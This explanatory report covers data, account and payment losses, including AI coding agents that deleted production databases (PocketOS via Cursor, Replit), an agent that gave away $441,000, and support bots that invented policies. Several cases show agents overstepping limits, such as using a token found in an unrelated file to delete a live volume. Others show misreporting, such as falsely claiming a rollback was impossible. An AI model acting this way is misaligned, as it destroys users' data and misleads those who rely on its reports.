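None of the three customers has reported receiving compensation. Google expressed regret to UniSuper in its published report but mentioned no payment, and Railway's incident report doesn't mention a credit. Balog directed Boudih to AWS's credits for open-source developers, which Boudih described as recognition of open-source work and "not as compensation".

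Termination clauses matter more to a customer who wants the data back. They typically let a provider suspend a customer at once over a security risk, suspected abuse or unpaid bills, and end the contract after a notice period. Some give the customer time to copy its data out afterwards. A customer with enough bargaining power could ask for a fixed retention period after any suspension, a warning to two named people before deletion, and a contact who can stop the deletion. These terms would require some storage and staff time from the provider, and they would have helped Boudih far more than a refund. He would still have needed someone at AWS to apply them, because AWS was already publishing a 90-day timetable when its staff told him his resources were gone.

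## AI coding agents that deleted databases and files

An AI coding agent writes and runs code for a user, with whatever access it can get from the user's computer. When it deletes something by mistake, recovery depends on backups or on the company that stores the data, as there is no ban to appeal. On Friday 24 April 2026, less than a month before Google Cloud suspended Railway's account, an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a Railway customer. Car rental firms use the small company's software to manage bookings, payments and vehicles.

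### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gave the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which he posted on X the next day. He was using Cursor, a popular AI coding tool, with Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model.

The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a test version of the software that customers never see. It encountered a credential mismatch and set out to fix it by deleting a volume, the virtual disk that holds a database, at Railway. It needed a token, a string of characters that lets a program act on an account, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also worked for everything else in the account.

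The agent then sent a single command, "volumeDelete", to Railway's API, and Railway's system carried it out immediately. This deleted the volume holding the live records that PocketOS's customers relied on, along with the volume's backups. Crane says it took nine seconds. The newest copy he could still access was three months old.

Within ten minutes Crane had alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on X. Cooper replied that this "1000% shouldn't be possible". More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. Crane complains in the same post that Cooper had not responded publicly. That seems inconsistent with the reply he quotes, though the reply didn't say whether the data could be recovered.

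### What Railway recovered

Railway recovered the data. Its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab wrote in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that PocketOS was "back up with all their data". Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, reports that Crane later posted that Railway had recovered the more recent data. The two men disagreed about nearly everything else, so their agreement on the recovery is good evidence that it happened, though only Abdelwahab wrote that all the data was restored.

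The deletion was therefore reversible, but PocketOS could not reverse it itself and had to wait for Railway to act. Crane wrote his post before the recovery, so anyone who reads only that post will think the data was permanently lost.

Abdelwahab describes two kinds of backup. Customers can schedule their own, and Railway keeps "disaster backups" of every customer's data at another site in case it loses hardware or a whole data center. He doesn't specify which kind restored PocketOS's data. He writes that the deletion made the customer's own backups "look unavailable" on the dashboard, but Railway had written in its documentation before the incident that "wiping a volume deletes all backups." Both statements could be true if Railway's system hides backups first and erases them later.

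The disaster backups are awkward for Railway because other customers had already asked for this kind of help. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a customer used the same command on the wrong volume and lost a production database. The customer asked in *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) whether Railway had any copy, even a low-level snapshot of its own. A Railway employee replied that the command "performs an immediate, permanent deletion without a grace period", and offered nothing. A day later, another customer asked the same question about three months of data in *Volume accidentally overwritten* (mihaelgirotto01-ai, 2026). Railway's support bot answered, "We do not have infrastructure-level snapshots beyond what you configure".

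An overwritten volume is a different problem from a deleted one, since a later backup may contain only the new data. But the bot's denial was general, and Abdelwahab wrote two weeks later that Railway keeps disaster backups whether or not the customer configures any. Perhaps those backups didn't cover these volumes, or restoring from them takes so much work that Railway does it only in emergencies, or the employee and whoever set up the bot didn't know about them. Crane also had the chief executive's attention and a widely shared post, while Antjanlaban had a forum thread that a bot marked as "solved" for inactivity.

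#### The 48-hour window

Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), published on 1 May, announced that volumes deleted through the API would stay recoverable for 48 hours, as volumes deleted through the dashboard already did. Crane noticed the deletion within minutes, so with the new window he could have undone it himself, and the disruption to his customers might have lasted an hour instead of a weekend.

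Two days is still short. If an agent deletes a volume at 6 p.m. on a Friday, the restoration window closes at 6 p.m. on Sunday, before most offices reopen. Railway emails the owner a restoration link, but this helps only if someone reads the email in time.

The window also covers only deletion of the volume. In May, muckenhammer-create (2026) asked for help in *Production Data Loss* after accidentally replacing a volume, and was told to look for the restoration email. This would work only if the old volume had been deleted and not wiped. In September, pernorrgren reported in *Volume data loss* that every table in a course database was empty on an otherwise healthy disk, and Railway's bot refused to help with that kind of loss. An agent that empties the tables can do as much damage as one that deletes the disk, but the new window doesn't cover that loss.

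In August 2026, Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* still warned that the command "will permanently delete the volume and all its data", although a deleted volume could by then be recovered within 48 hours. The exaggeration is useful to someone about to delete a volume, but it harms someone who has just deleted one, because they may not learn in time that they can recover it.

### Four causes

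The agent made a deletion that nobody had asked for, assuming without checking that it would affect only staging. That would be an easy mistake to make, because Railway distinguishes between a volume and a "volume instance", which is the volume as it exists in one environment. A commenter on Hacker News inferred that PocketOS had used one volume for both staging and production. If so, the agent deleted the disk it meant to delete but was wrong about what was on it. Crane's post neither confirms this nor rules it out.

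Of the causes, the token is the one Crane and Railway contradict each other on most directly. Crane writes that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning all-powerful, and that customers had been asking for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed. Customers could limit a token to a workspace, a project or a single environment, but the creation process didn't make this choice obvious, and PocketOS ended up with the broadest kind.

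The tokens Abdelwahab lists restrict where a program can act, while Crane wanted to restrict what it can do. Web domains normally belong to the live site, so a token for managing them would probably have needed access to production, and the agent could presumably still have used that access to delete the production volume. Only a token limited to changing domains would clearly have stopped it. Abdelwahab mentions fine-grained permissions for outside apps that log in through Railway, but not for the kind of token PocketOS had stored.

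Crane also blames the API for carrying out the command without asking for confirmation. Several programmers on Hacker News objected that programs use APIs so that nobody has to type "yes", and one wrote that an agent would simply have confirmed. Crane had anticipated this and asked for a confirmation the agent couldn't complete by itself, such as a text message to a person. Another commenter had built APIs that answer a dangerous request with a list of what it would destroy and a one-time code for going ahead. That might have worked here if the agent had read the list and recognized production data on it. Delaying the deletion is more dependable because it works even if the agent never reconsiders.

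The last cause is that the backups were deleted along with the original data. Crane is right that such backups protect against very little. But Railway disclosed this in its documentation, and a business with daily bookings needs a copy somewhere else that is less than three months old. PocketOS had no such copy, unlike UniSuper, which had one with another provider when Google Cloud deleted its systems.

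### Why the confession explains little

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it. The reply, which made the story famous, began by quoting an instruction in capitals never to guess. The agent then wrote that it had guessed, and added, "I violated every principle I was given". Crane presents this as the agent "on the record, in writing".

A language model produces such an answer as it does any other text, by continuing the conversation so far. It can reread the commands in that conversation but has no separate memory of what went on inside it when it produced them, so its explanation is a reconstruction, much as an outsider's would be. The question also made an apology more likely. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* notes that AI agents tend to give users answers that please them, and an apology will please an angry customer asking about a deleted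 database more than a technical defense will.

The agent may have overstated its own fault. The system rule it quoted forbids destructive "git commands" unless the user asks for them. Git is a program that tracks changes to code, so the rule as quoted didn't cover deleting a disk at a hosting company. A sensible agent would still have understood the rule's purpose and stopped.

The confession is still useful where someone can check it. Railway confirms the command and the stored token. A log of everything the agent opened would make it easy to check its statement that it never read Railway's documentation. The best evidence of why it chose deletion would be whatever it wrote before the command, when it was not yet explaining a mistake. Crane's post reproduces the command and the confession but not the steps in between.

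Other agents have apologized just as fluently. In November 2026 Claude told a law professor that it had deleted his files "through my own carelessness", according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. Carelessness is a reason we give for people's mistakes, but an agent's mistake might come from a missing check, a misread path or an instruction lost in a long session, and the apology doesn't show which.

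### Who took responsibility

Crane called the incident "a Cursor failure, a Railway failure, and a backup-architecture failure". He thought Railway's failures were arguably worse than Cursor's because they affected every customer with live data on its platform. He left Anthropic's responsibility for a later post and said little about his own. When critics wrote that he had given the agent too much access, he replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it", according to Information Age.

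That answer is true, but it is a weak defense, because an agent can search every file it is allowed to read, including unrelated files that a person looking for a token would have no reason to open. In a single informal test of his own setup, a Hacker News commenter asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to find the secret key it was running on. Although he had restricted which files it could read, it found the key in a couple of minutes by searching for the characters such keys start with.

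Railway accepted part of the blame. Abdelwahab wrote that the API had treated the request like any other authenticated command and that the agent had chosen the deletion on its own. But he conceded that the API lacked the dashboard's protection, a gap Railway fixed within days, and that the token process was confusing. He also recommended Railway's newer connection for AI tools, saying that because its tools are predefined, "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". That overstates its safety, because an agent can still misuse a predefined tool that can do damage.

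Cursor's position is known mostly from its marketing, which Crane quotes against it. Its documentation advertised "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop commands that would destroy production systems, and a Plan Mode in which the agent can only read until the user approves its plan. Crane adds that in December 2025 a Cursor employee admitted a "critical bug" in Plan Mode, after an agent deleted files despite an order to stop. Hacker News users also quoted a message he wrote on X saying that his own agent had been in Plan Mode at the time. If that is right, it is the most damaging fact about Cursor in the affair, because Plan Mode is meant to prevent such changes. His long post doesn't mention this, but Cursor's logs would show which mode was on.

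Anthropic had not responded to Live Science's request for comment when the article was published. Crane argues that he had bought the best model available and given it explicit safety rules, so nobody could tell him he should have paid for a better one. Anthropic can train a model to be less likely to delete things, while Cursor runs the commands and can therefore block one or hold it until the user agrees.

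Most commenters on Hacker News blamed Crane. A few defended him, saying that Cursor had promised safeguards and that customers have to trust suppliers at some point. Will Madden argues in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (2026) that such deletions "aren't really agent failures" but failures of the tools that let them happen. Madden's company, Prisma, makes database tools and was promoting a new one, so the argument is also a sales pitch, though it fits the PocketOS case fairly well.

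The fairest way to divide responsibility is by what each party could have known. PocketOS could have read that deleting the volume would also delete its backups, and it chose to keep no recent copy elsewhere. It had much less chance of learning what its token could do, because Railway's process didn't make that clear. Cursor and Anthropic were responsible for an agent that searched for credentials and used them to do something nobody had requested. Only Railway could reverse the deletion, so it was responsible for the long wait for an answer, whoever had caused the problem.

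### What PocketOS's customers could do

The rental firms had not chosen Cursor or Railway, and probably had no contract with either. On Saturday morning people came to collect cars, and the firms had no record of who they were because bookings and new customer records from the past three months were missing. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from calendars, confirmation emails and the records of Stripe, which processes their payments.

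PocketOS customers who had signed up after the old copy was made no longer had accounts, but Stripe kept charging them. Crane expected this to take weeks to sort out. When Railway restored the deleted database, PocketOS presumably had to merge it with a weekend of bookings that people had entered by hand.

The rental firms would ordinarily have had to claim from their own supplier, PocketOS, like Railway's customers after Google suspended Railway. Crane had contacted lawyers. A lawsuit over one lost Saturday is rarely worthwhile for a small rental firm, and a daily export of its bookings would have helped it more than any claim.

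PocketOS did notify its customers. According to a comment on Hacker News, it blamed "an infrastructure incident at one of our service providers" on its website. If the comment quotes the notice correctly, customers learned that there was an outage but not that PocketOS's own AI agent had caused it. They would have needed to know that to decide whether to leave their data with PocketOS.

### Replit, July 2025

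The best-documented earlier case happened on Replit, a service for "vibe coding", in which a user describes software in ordinary language and an AI agent builds it. Jason Lemkin, who runs the business software community SaaStr, had been building an app there for nine days when the agent deleted its production database. By SaaStr's count, the lost records covered 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change anything, and had repeated it eleven times in capital letters.

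Again the agent was working on live data during development. Replit gave each app a single database for both testing and real use, which Lemkin hadn't realized. The agent ran destructive commands in response to empty query results.

Replit's agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback, a return to an earlier saved state, was impossible. These claims could have done more harm than the deletion, but Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data anyway. Replit's documentation, which The Stack quotes, already explained that a rollback covers database changes. SaaStr writes that the agent had no access to that documentation, so it may have made up an answer and presented it as fact. Nothing SaaStr reports shows that the agent knew its answer was false, though SaaStr calls it lying.

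The false answer could have ended the search for the data, as could Microsoft's email to Joshua Khane. A reported deletion may also not have happened. *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* (danniel-porto, 2026) reported that Railway's own assistant had erased a database, but Railway's bot pointed out that the user's screenshots showed the changes as "Discarded", so the data should still be there. Anyone in this position should check the storage company's records before acting on an agent's account of its own work.

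Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and wrote that it "should never be possible". Cooper used almost the same words nine months later. In both cases the host's design had made the deletion possible. Masad promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation, NDTV reports, and Replit began separating test databases from live ones. It also announced a mode in which the agent can only plan, which SaaStr doubted would enforce a code freeze because users have to leave that mode to get any work done.

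### The 2026 deletions compared

Later reports are less detailed. In July 2026, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one and destroyed it, and that backups saved only part of the data. If the report is accurate, this developer permanently lost data, unlike Crane and Lemkin, but the case got far less attention than theirs.

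In September, Claude Code reportedly deleted about 48,000 project files in 103 seconds. The user had told it to change only a test copy, according to Riley Cross's *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (2026). The cause was apparently a Windows junction, a link that makes a folder in one place appear inside another, so a program that empties the copy can follow the link and empty the original. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes the deletion as alleged.

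Cross also covers the law professor, William Baude of the University of Chicago. On 4 November he asked Claude to renumber some pages, and Claude deleted his syllabus and a year of lecture notes. He recovered them because Dropbox, an online storage service, keeps old versions of files where Claude couldn't reach them.

| Case | What the agent deleted | Recovered? | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
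| SaaStr on Replit, July 2025 | Live database | Yes | Strong: the customer's own account, and Replit's chief executive admitted the deletion |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Live database and its backups | Yes | Strong: customer and host agree on the command and the recovery |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Live database | In part | Weak: a news report of one developer's loss |
| Claude Code, September 2026 | About 48,000 files | Unclear | Weak: press reports of an allegation, though the mechanism is plausible |
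| William Baude, November 2026 | Syllabus and lecture notes | Yes | Moderate: a named person, a date and a specific means of recovery, but only through the press |

Two more headlines, both from Tom's Hardware, are also weak evidence. *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* reports that the agent mistook a developer's home directory for a temporary backup. In *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, the apparent cause was a mix-up between two variables, after Anthropic's safety system had switched the user to an older model.

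In most of these cases the agent thought it was deleting something disposable, such as a test database, a test copy or a temporary folder, but the name or path pointed to real data or files. People make this mistake too. Antjanlaban, a customer with two volumes attached to the same place, picked the wrong one, by their own account. An agent makes the mistake faster, and may do so while nobody is watching.

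### How often agents do this

None of these reports gives a rate, because nobody counts the sessions in which nothing went wrong. If developers ran 10 million agent sessions a day and one in 10 million destroyed something important, there would be 365 such incidents a year. The few cases that reach the press could fit that rate, a much lower one, or a much higher one if most victims keep quiet out of embarrassment.

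Lists that companies and critics compile don't solve this. Crane's post includes a deletion that cost $57,000 and a user who lost a dissertation. Madden mentions an agent whose response to a warning led to the loss of 87 tables. These are leads that still need checking, because Crane was angry with Cursor, Madden had a product to sell, and the same incident can easily appear on several lists.

A language model picks each piece of text from a range of possibilities, and some programmers argue that this makes disaster inevitable. One Hacker News commenter wrote that any sequence can come up, including the one that destroys your database. Others replied, correctly, that the usual settings discard the least likely options, which makes most sequences impossible in practice. But those settings wouldn't necessarily discard a destructive command, because deleting a disk and starting again is a fairly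 ordinary next step for an agent trying to repair a broken test system.

A direct test would rebuild PocketOS's situation with fake data: a credential error in staging, a powerful token in an unrelated file, and a volume that turns out to hold the live records. Researchers would run an agent through it several hundred times and count the deletions, then repeat the test without the safety rules or with a weaker token, to see how much each one matters. They would need many runs. If an agent deleted nothing in 300 attempts, the true rate could still be as high as about

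3 ÷ 300 = 1%

at the usual 95% confidence level, which is far too high for a tool that thousands of companies connect to their live systems. Vendors do run tests of this general kind. Cooper's first reply to Crane included the words "We have evals for this", and Abdelwahab writes that Railway continuously tests its own agent against real-world cases, but neither gave a failure rate. Testing Railway's agent would in any case reveal little about Cursor's, which reached the database with a token it had found on a customer's machine.

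## Money in bank accounts, payment systems and blockchains

After a mistaken payment, a bank can credit the customer with the same amount even if it never recovers the original sum. Payment law in many countries sets deadlines for correcting errors and specifies who pays for them. A blockchain, the shared ledger behind a cryptocurrency, usually has no bank to make such a correction.

The law protects payments better than it protects accounts. A customer whose bank freezes a whole account can have fewer rights than one who disputes a $20 card payment.

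### How an alert freezes an account

Banks use software to detect fraud and money laundering. Fraud systems look for thieves using a customer's account and must act within seconds, before the money leaves. They score each payment on signals such as a new device, an unfamiliar recipient or an unusual amount, and can block the payment or the account automatically. Money-laundering systems look for customers who may be moving criminal money themselves. They search weeks or months of transactions for patterns such as repeated cash deposits just below $10,000, above which US banks must report cash, or money that arrives from many strangers and leaves immediately. An analyst normally reviews the resulting alerts and either dismisses them or reports the customer to the authorities. The bank may then close the account, because monitoring a suspicious customer can cost more than the account earns.

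Someone who collects money from 20 friends for a group holiday can produce the same pattern of payments as a launderer. Since few customers launder money, even an accurate system will flag many innocent customers.

The bank may be forbidden to explain its actions to the customer. The US Bank Secrecy Act bars a bank from telling a customer that it has filed a suspicious activity report. In the UK, under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, bank employees who reveal such a report can go to prison if the disclosure is likely to harm an investigation. British banks can also commit an offence by paying out money they suspect is criminal, so they ask the National Crime Agency for consent. The agency has seven working days to refuse. A refusal blocks the payment for another 31 days, and a court can extend that.

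The secrecy makes sense because a launderer who learns of a report can move the money and destroy evidence. But an innocent customer can't answer an accusation without knowing what it is. The American ban covers the report and anything that would reveal it, not the underlying transactions, so a bank could often ask where a deposit came from without mentioning a report. A cautious employee may still say nothing, because silence carries no legal risk for them.

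### Bank of America's fraud filter

In 2020 Bank of America paid unemployment benefits on prepaid debit cards for California and other states. Criminals were stealing pandemic benefits on a huge scale, and many cardholders reported that money had disappeared from their cards. That autumn the bank began to screen these reports with an automated filter based on a simple set of flags. If the filter flagged a cardholder, the bank rejected the claim and froze the account, so people who had reported a theft could also lose access to the rest of their benefits.

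The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, found that the bank had used the filter in place of reasonable investigations, had applied it retroactively to claims it had already paid, and had made it hard for innocent people to get their accounts unfrozen. On 14 July 2022 the Bureau fined the bank $100 million, and another regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, fined it $125 million. The bank also had to pay cardholders lump sums for the harm of losing access, and those who claimed more got an individual review. The bank settled without admitting or denying the findings.

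The cardholders' money was recoverable throughout, but the order came nearly two years after the filter, and people living on unemployment benefits can't wait that long to pay their rent.

### Ten business days, or provisional credit

The rejected theft claims fell under Regulation E, the US rule on errors in electronic transfers to and from consumers' accounts. *Error Resolution Procedures Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E* (Benton, 2025) sets out the rule's deadlines.

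| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Customer reports the error | 60 days after the bank sends the statement that first shows it |
| Bank finishes investigating | 10 business days after the report, or 20 if the transfer came within 30 days of the first deposit |
| Bank finishes, if it needs longer | 45 calendar days after the report, or 90 for new accounts, foreign transfers and debit card purchases at a till |
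| Bank corrects an error it has found | One business day |
| Bank reports the result | Three business days after finishing |

A bank that takes the longer period must generally first pay the disputed amount back into the account, with any interest, and let the customer spend it during the investigation. The bank may hold back up to $50 of this provisional credit if it has reasonable grounds to believe the transfer was unauthorised. It can skip the credit if it asked for written confirmation of a spoken report and didn't receive it within 10 business days.

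Provisional credit makes the bank bear the cost of a slow investigation. If someone takes $1,500 from an account and the investigation lasts six weeks, the customer can still pay the rent with the credited money. The same principle could apply to a suspended account.

The bank must also prove that the customer authorised a transfer, or else treat it as unauthorised. It can't delay the investigation until the customer files a police report. If it finds no error, it can take the credit back, but it must explain its findings in writing and tell the customer of the right to request the documents it relied on. For five business days after notifying the customer, it must honour cheques and pre-arranged payments that the credit would have covered, without charging overdraft fees. It doesn't have to investigate the same complaint again if it followed the rules the first time.

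*Error Resolution Under Regulation E*, an article in the Federal Reserve publication Consumer Compliance Outlook, reports that examiners have found banks violating the rule by taking more than 10 business days without giving the credit they owed, or by leaving out the interest.

Regulation E does not count a bank's decision to freeze or close an account as an error, so a customer can't demand provisional credit merely because an account is frozen. The errors it lists include unauthorised and incorrect transfers, bookkeeping mistakes and cash machines that pay out the wrong amount. In the Bank of America case, the Bureau had to rely on a general ban on unfair practices to penalise the freezes.

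### Ninety days' notice in the UK

Since 28 April 2026, British law has required banks and other payment companies to give some customers at least 90 days' notice before closing their accounts, with an explanation "sufficiently detailed and specific" for the customer to understand why. The requirement comes from HM Treasury's *The Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025). The company must also explain how to complain to it and, where the customer has that right, to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial companies.

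The rule applies only to open-ended contracts that began on or after the start date. Anyone who already had an account in April 2026 keeps the old protection, so the rule will take years to reach most customers.

| Situation | Notice | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary closure, new contract | 90 days | Yes |
| Customer abused staff, or gave false information that led the company to accept them | No minimum, but without delay | Yes |
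| Company suspects serious crime, or can't complete required identity checks | None | None |
| Immigration law or a regulator requires the closure | None | None |
| Company believes the customer used the account while committing an offence in selling goods or services | None | None |
| Contract from before 28 April 2026 | Two months, if the contract allows closure | No duty under this rule |

Other legal duties, such as the secrecy rules, override the requirements to give notice and reasons where they conflict. Larger businesses can agree to give up the protection, but consumers, charities and the smallest firms can't. DLA Piper's *Terminating payment services* (2025), a law firm's summary, notes that the rules make no exception for credit or reputational risk. A bank that closes an account to protect its reputation must therefore give the full notice and state that reason.

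The rule protects customers much less if software has flagged them as possible criminals. An early draft let companies skip the notice only if they reasonably believed a serious crime was involved. After financial firms objected, the government lowered the test to "reasonable grounds to suspect", according to HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment)* (2025). The regulations don't specify whether an automated alert is enough to meet that test. If it is, people facing the most serious accusations will have the least chance to respond, as at Google and Meta. The rule also applies only when a contract ends, so a bank can freeze an account without triggering it.

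A separate British rule lets banks hold a payment for longer than usual if they suspect fraud. If the delay costs the payer interest or charges, the bank must cover them even if it acted lawfully, as TLT's *Legislative changes impacting payment account terms and processes* explains. An innocent customer can therefore recover these costs without proving that the bank was careless.

### Why nobody can recall a blockchain transfer

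To send cryptocurrency, the owner's software signs an instruction with a private key, a secret number that controls the wallet. Computers across the network check the signature and the balance, but not whether the owner meant to send the money, and then add the transfer to the shared ledger. Taking the money back would require the recipient's key, so the sender usually has to ask the recipient to return it.

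People who take misdirected tokens sometimes return them voluntarily. In June 2022 a stranger took tokens intended for the trading firm Wintermute from an address the firm had not yet secured. Fortune (2022) reported that the stranger returned about 17 million of them, worth $15 million, after sending one million to a co-founder of Ethereum, a major blockchain. Wintermute's partners could not have forced the stranger to return any.

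There are a few exceptions. In 2016 most of Ethereum's users adopted new software that undid a large theft, but nobody will organise that to fix one person's typing error. The issuers of some tokens can freeze them, which can stop a thief but also gives the issuer the same power over customers that a bank has. The writer Molly White describes a lawsuit in which the investor Justin Sun asked a court to order World Liberty, a cryptocurrency company linked to the Trump family, to unfreeze his tokens and not to destroy them.

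### An AI agent gives away $441,000

In February 2026 Nik Pash, who worked at OpenAI, gave an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde a wallet with $50,000 in cryptocurrency and told it to become a millionaire. The agent attracted thousands of followers on X. Strangers created a token named after it and sent it 5% of the supply. The agent began regularly giving small amounts to people who asked.

According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, one user asked an agent for about $300 in cryptocurrency, supposedly to treat his uncle's tetanus. The agent sent him its entire holding of the token, about 53 million units with a market value of roughly $441,000.

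Pash later explained that the agent's previous session had crashed because a tool's name was too long, and that the agent had not saved its recent memory. After the restart, it retained its personality and its habit of giving tokens away, but had no memory of already owning millions of them. It bought a small amount to give to the user, checked its balance, mistook the total for the new purchase and sent it all.

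There is no reliable report that any of the tokens were returned. The recipient sold them within about 15 minutes for around $40,000. Before the sale, he could have sent them back. He got much less than $441,000 because there weren't enough buyers at the quoted price, so that figure overstates what Pash could have earned by selling them. The agent had also received the tokens for free. Some traders suspected a publicity stunt, which can't be confirmed or ruled out from the ledger because it doesn't record intent.

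If the explanation is right, a limit on single payments would have prevented the loss. A wallet that required Pash's approval for payments above $500 would have let the intended gift through and stopped the actual one. Pash had written that he focused less on guardrails than on giving the agent desires and autonomy.

### Who pays when a customer's agent gets it wrong

Pash owned the agent and the wallet, so the loss was his. When a customer's agent pays from a bank account, the loss could fall on the customer, the bank or the company that provides the agent.

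In October 2026 several large US banks avoided the question by blocking or limiting such agents' access to accounts. Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, reports that Citi did not let outside agents log in to customers' accounts or make transactions, though some approved services could still read account data. JPMorgan Chase announced a block until it had built its own protections. Bank of America limited access while it worked out who would be liable for AI-authorised payments, and wanted a human to approve money leaving an account.

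The banks also have a financial reason to keep agents out. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest, and agents could move that money to accounts that do. Albu cites an estimate that paying 3% on it would cost the three banks $47 billion a year. The danger to customers may be real, but there is little public evidence of its size. Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026) mentions an Axios report that some agents had tried to act independently of users' instructions. The article adds that Morgan Stanley had seen no such cases, and that the head of the broker Charles Schwab said the firm had not had to block many agents.

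Dunya News also states that a payment can't count as unauthorised if the customer shared the login. This is close to the official reading of Regulation E for an agent that makes a mistake. A customer who gives someone access to an account is liable for that person's transfers, even those that go beyond what the customer allowed, until the customer tells the bank to stop accepting them. If an agent with the customer's password is told to pay a $120 bill and sends $1,200 to the wrong company, the customer would probably bear the loss unless the recipient returned the money or the agent's provider paid. But the regulators who wrote this guidance had people such as relatives and colleagues in mind, and whether it covers software is unsettled.

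In November, Citi changed its terms to treat everything a customer's outside agent does as the customer's own act, even if someone has hacked the agent, according to *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026). A court may not enforce this term. The customer gave the login to the agent, not to the thief, and US law does not let a contract take away consumers' rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which Regulation E implements. But even an unenforceable term can still stop customers who believe it from filing a claim.

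*Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (PYMNTS, 2026) points out that a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the customer authorised. The bank has to prove that a disputed payment was authorised, but the customer gave the instructions in a conversation with the agent, and the AI company may store that conversation. If each payment came with a signed record of the permitted amount and recipient, the bank could refuse a $1,200 payment when the customer had approved $120.

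In December, PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported that California was examining whether major banks were unfairly shifting AI agent losses to their customers.

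## AI support agents, handoffs to staff and California's 2026 law

Companies also use AI agents to answer customers who have lost an account or a payment. These agents can settle simple requests in seconds. When an agent can't resolve a problem, the customer depends on the handoff to an employee and on what that employee can see and change.

### How AI-run support works

A typical AI support agent is a language model connected to a company's help pages and some of its customer records. Software gives the model the customer's message, the company's instructions and any help pages that seem relevant. The model then writes a reply or calls a tool, for example to look up an order. It can access only the records the company has connected, which may include the customer's subscription and recent payments but not the fraud team's notes or the image that led to a ban. One reason to leave these out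 is that a persistent questioner might get the model to reveal them.

The tools also determine what the agent can change. A company might let it correct a delivery address or refund $20, require an employee's approval for larger refunds, and give it no tool for lifting a ban. An agent without that tool can still write that a ban is final, and the customer can't tell whether anyone at the company decided that.

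Companies decide when an AI agent hands a case to an employee. Common triggers are a direct request for a person, a sensitive subject such as a legal threat, several failed answers in a row, or a tool error. The employee then receives a ticket with the conversation, usually a summary written by the AI, and ideally a log of every tool the agent used. Employees under time pressure will read the summary first. If it reads only "customer disputes ban", the employee may never learn that the customer had reported a hacker the day before.

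Pricing can discourage handoffs. Some vendors charge for each conversation their software resolves, and may count a conversation as resolved when the customer leaves without asking for anything else, even if the customer gave up. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that Zendesk, a large vendor of support software, no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes. This at least means businesses don't pay extra for the software when their staff have to solve the problem instead.

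### The policy that Cursor's bot invented

In April 2025, users of the coding tool Cursor found that the program logged them out when they switched between computers. One of them emailed support, and an AI agent signing as "Sam" replied that Cursor allowed only one device per subscription as a security feature. Cursor had no such policy. The user posted the answer on Reddit, and other customers said they were cancelling.

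Michael Truell, a Cursor co-founder, then wrote that customers could use several machines and that the reply was an error by a "front-line AI support bot". A recent change to how Cursor secured logins had apparently caused the logouts. The company refunded the user and began labelling AI replies in its support email.

Nobody lost data, and Cursor corrected the mistake quickly. But the invented policy made a fault that an engineer could fix look like a rule that customers could only accept or leave over. A support agent that doesn't know the cause of a problem should hand it to staff, but a made-up explanation makes that seem unnecessary. The customer also had no reason to ask for a human, because the agent appeared to be one.

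### Moffatt v. Air Canada

On 11 November 2022, Jake Moffatt visited Air Canada's website to book a flight to Toronto after his grandmother's death. According to Hong and Foster in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149 (CanLII)*, the airline's chatbot told him he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after flying. He paid the full fare and applied for a partial refund on 17 November. Air Canada refused because the policy on its website didn't allow applications after the trip.

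Moffatt kept writing to the airline. According to Business Law Today, the airline eventually admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". Its representative pointed out that the chatbot had linked to the correct page. The representative also said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot, but Moffatt still didn't get his refund.

He took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that this in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission". He answered that a chatbot is just a part of the company's website. *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (Low, 2024)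 reproduces the passage, which suggests that "separate legal entity" was Rivers's description of the argument, though many reports attribute the phrase to the airline.

*Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024) reports that Rivers found the airline owed its chatbot's users a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Rivers awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages.

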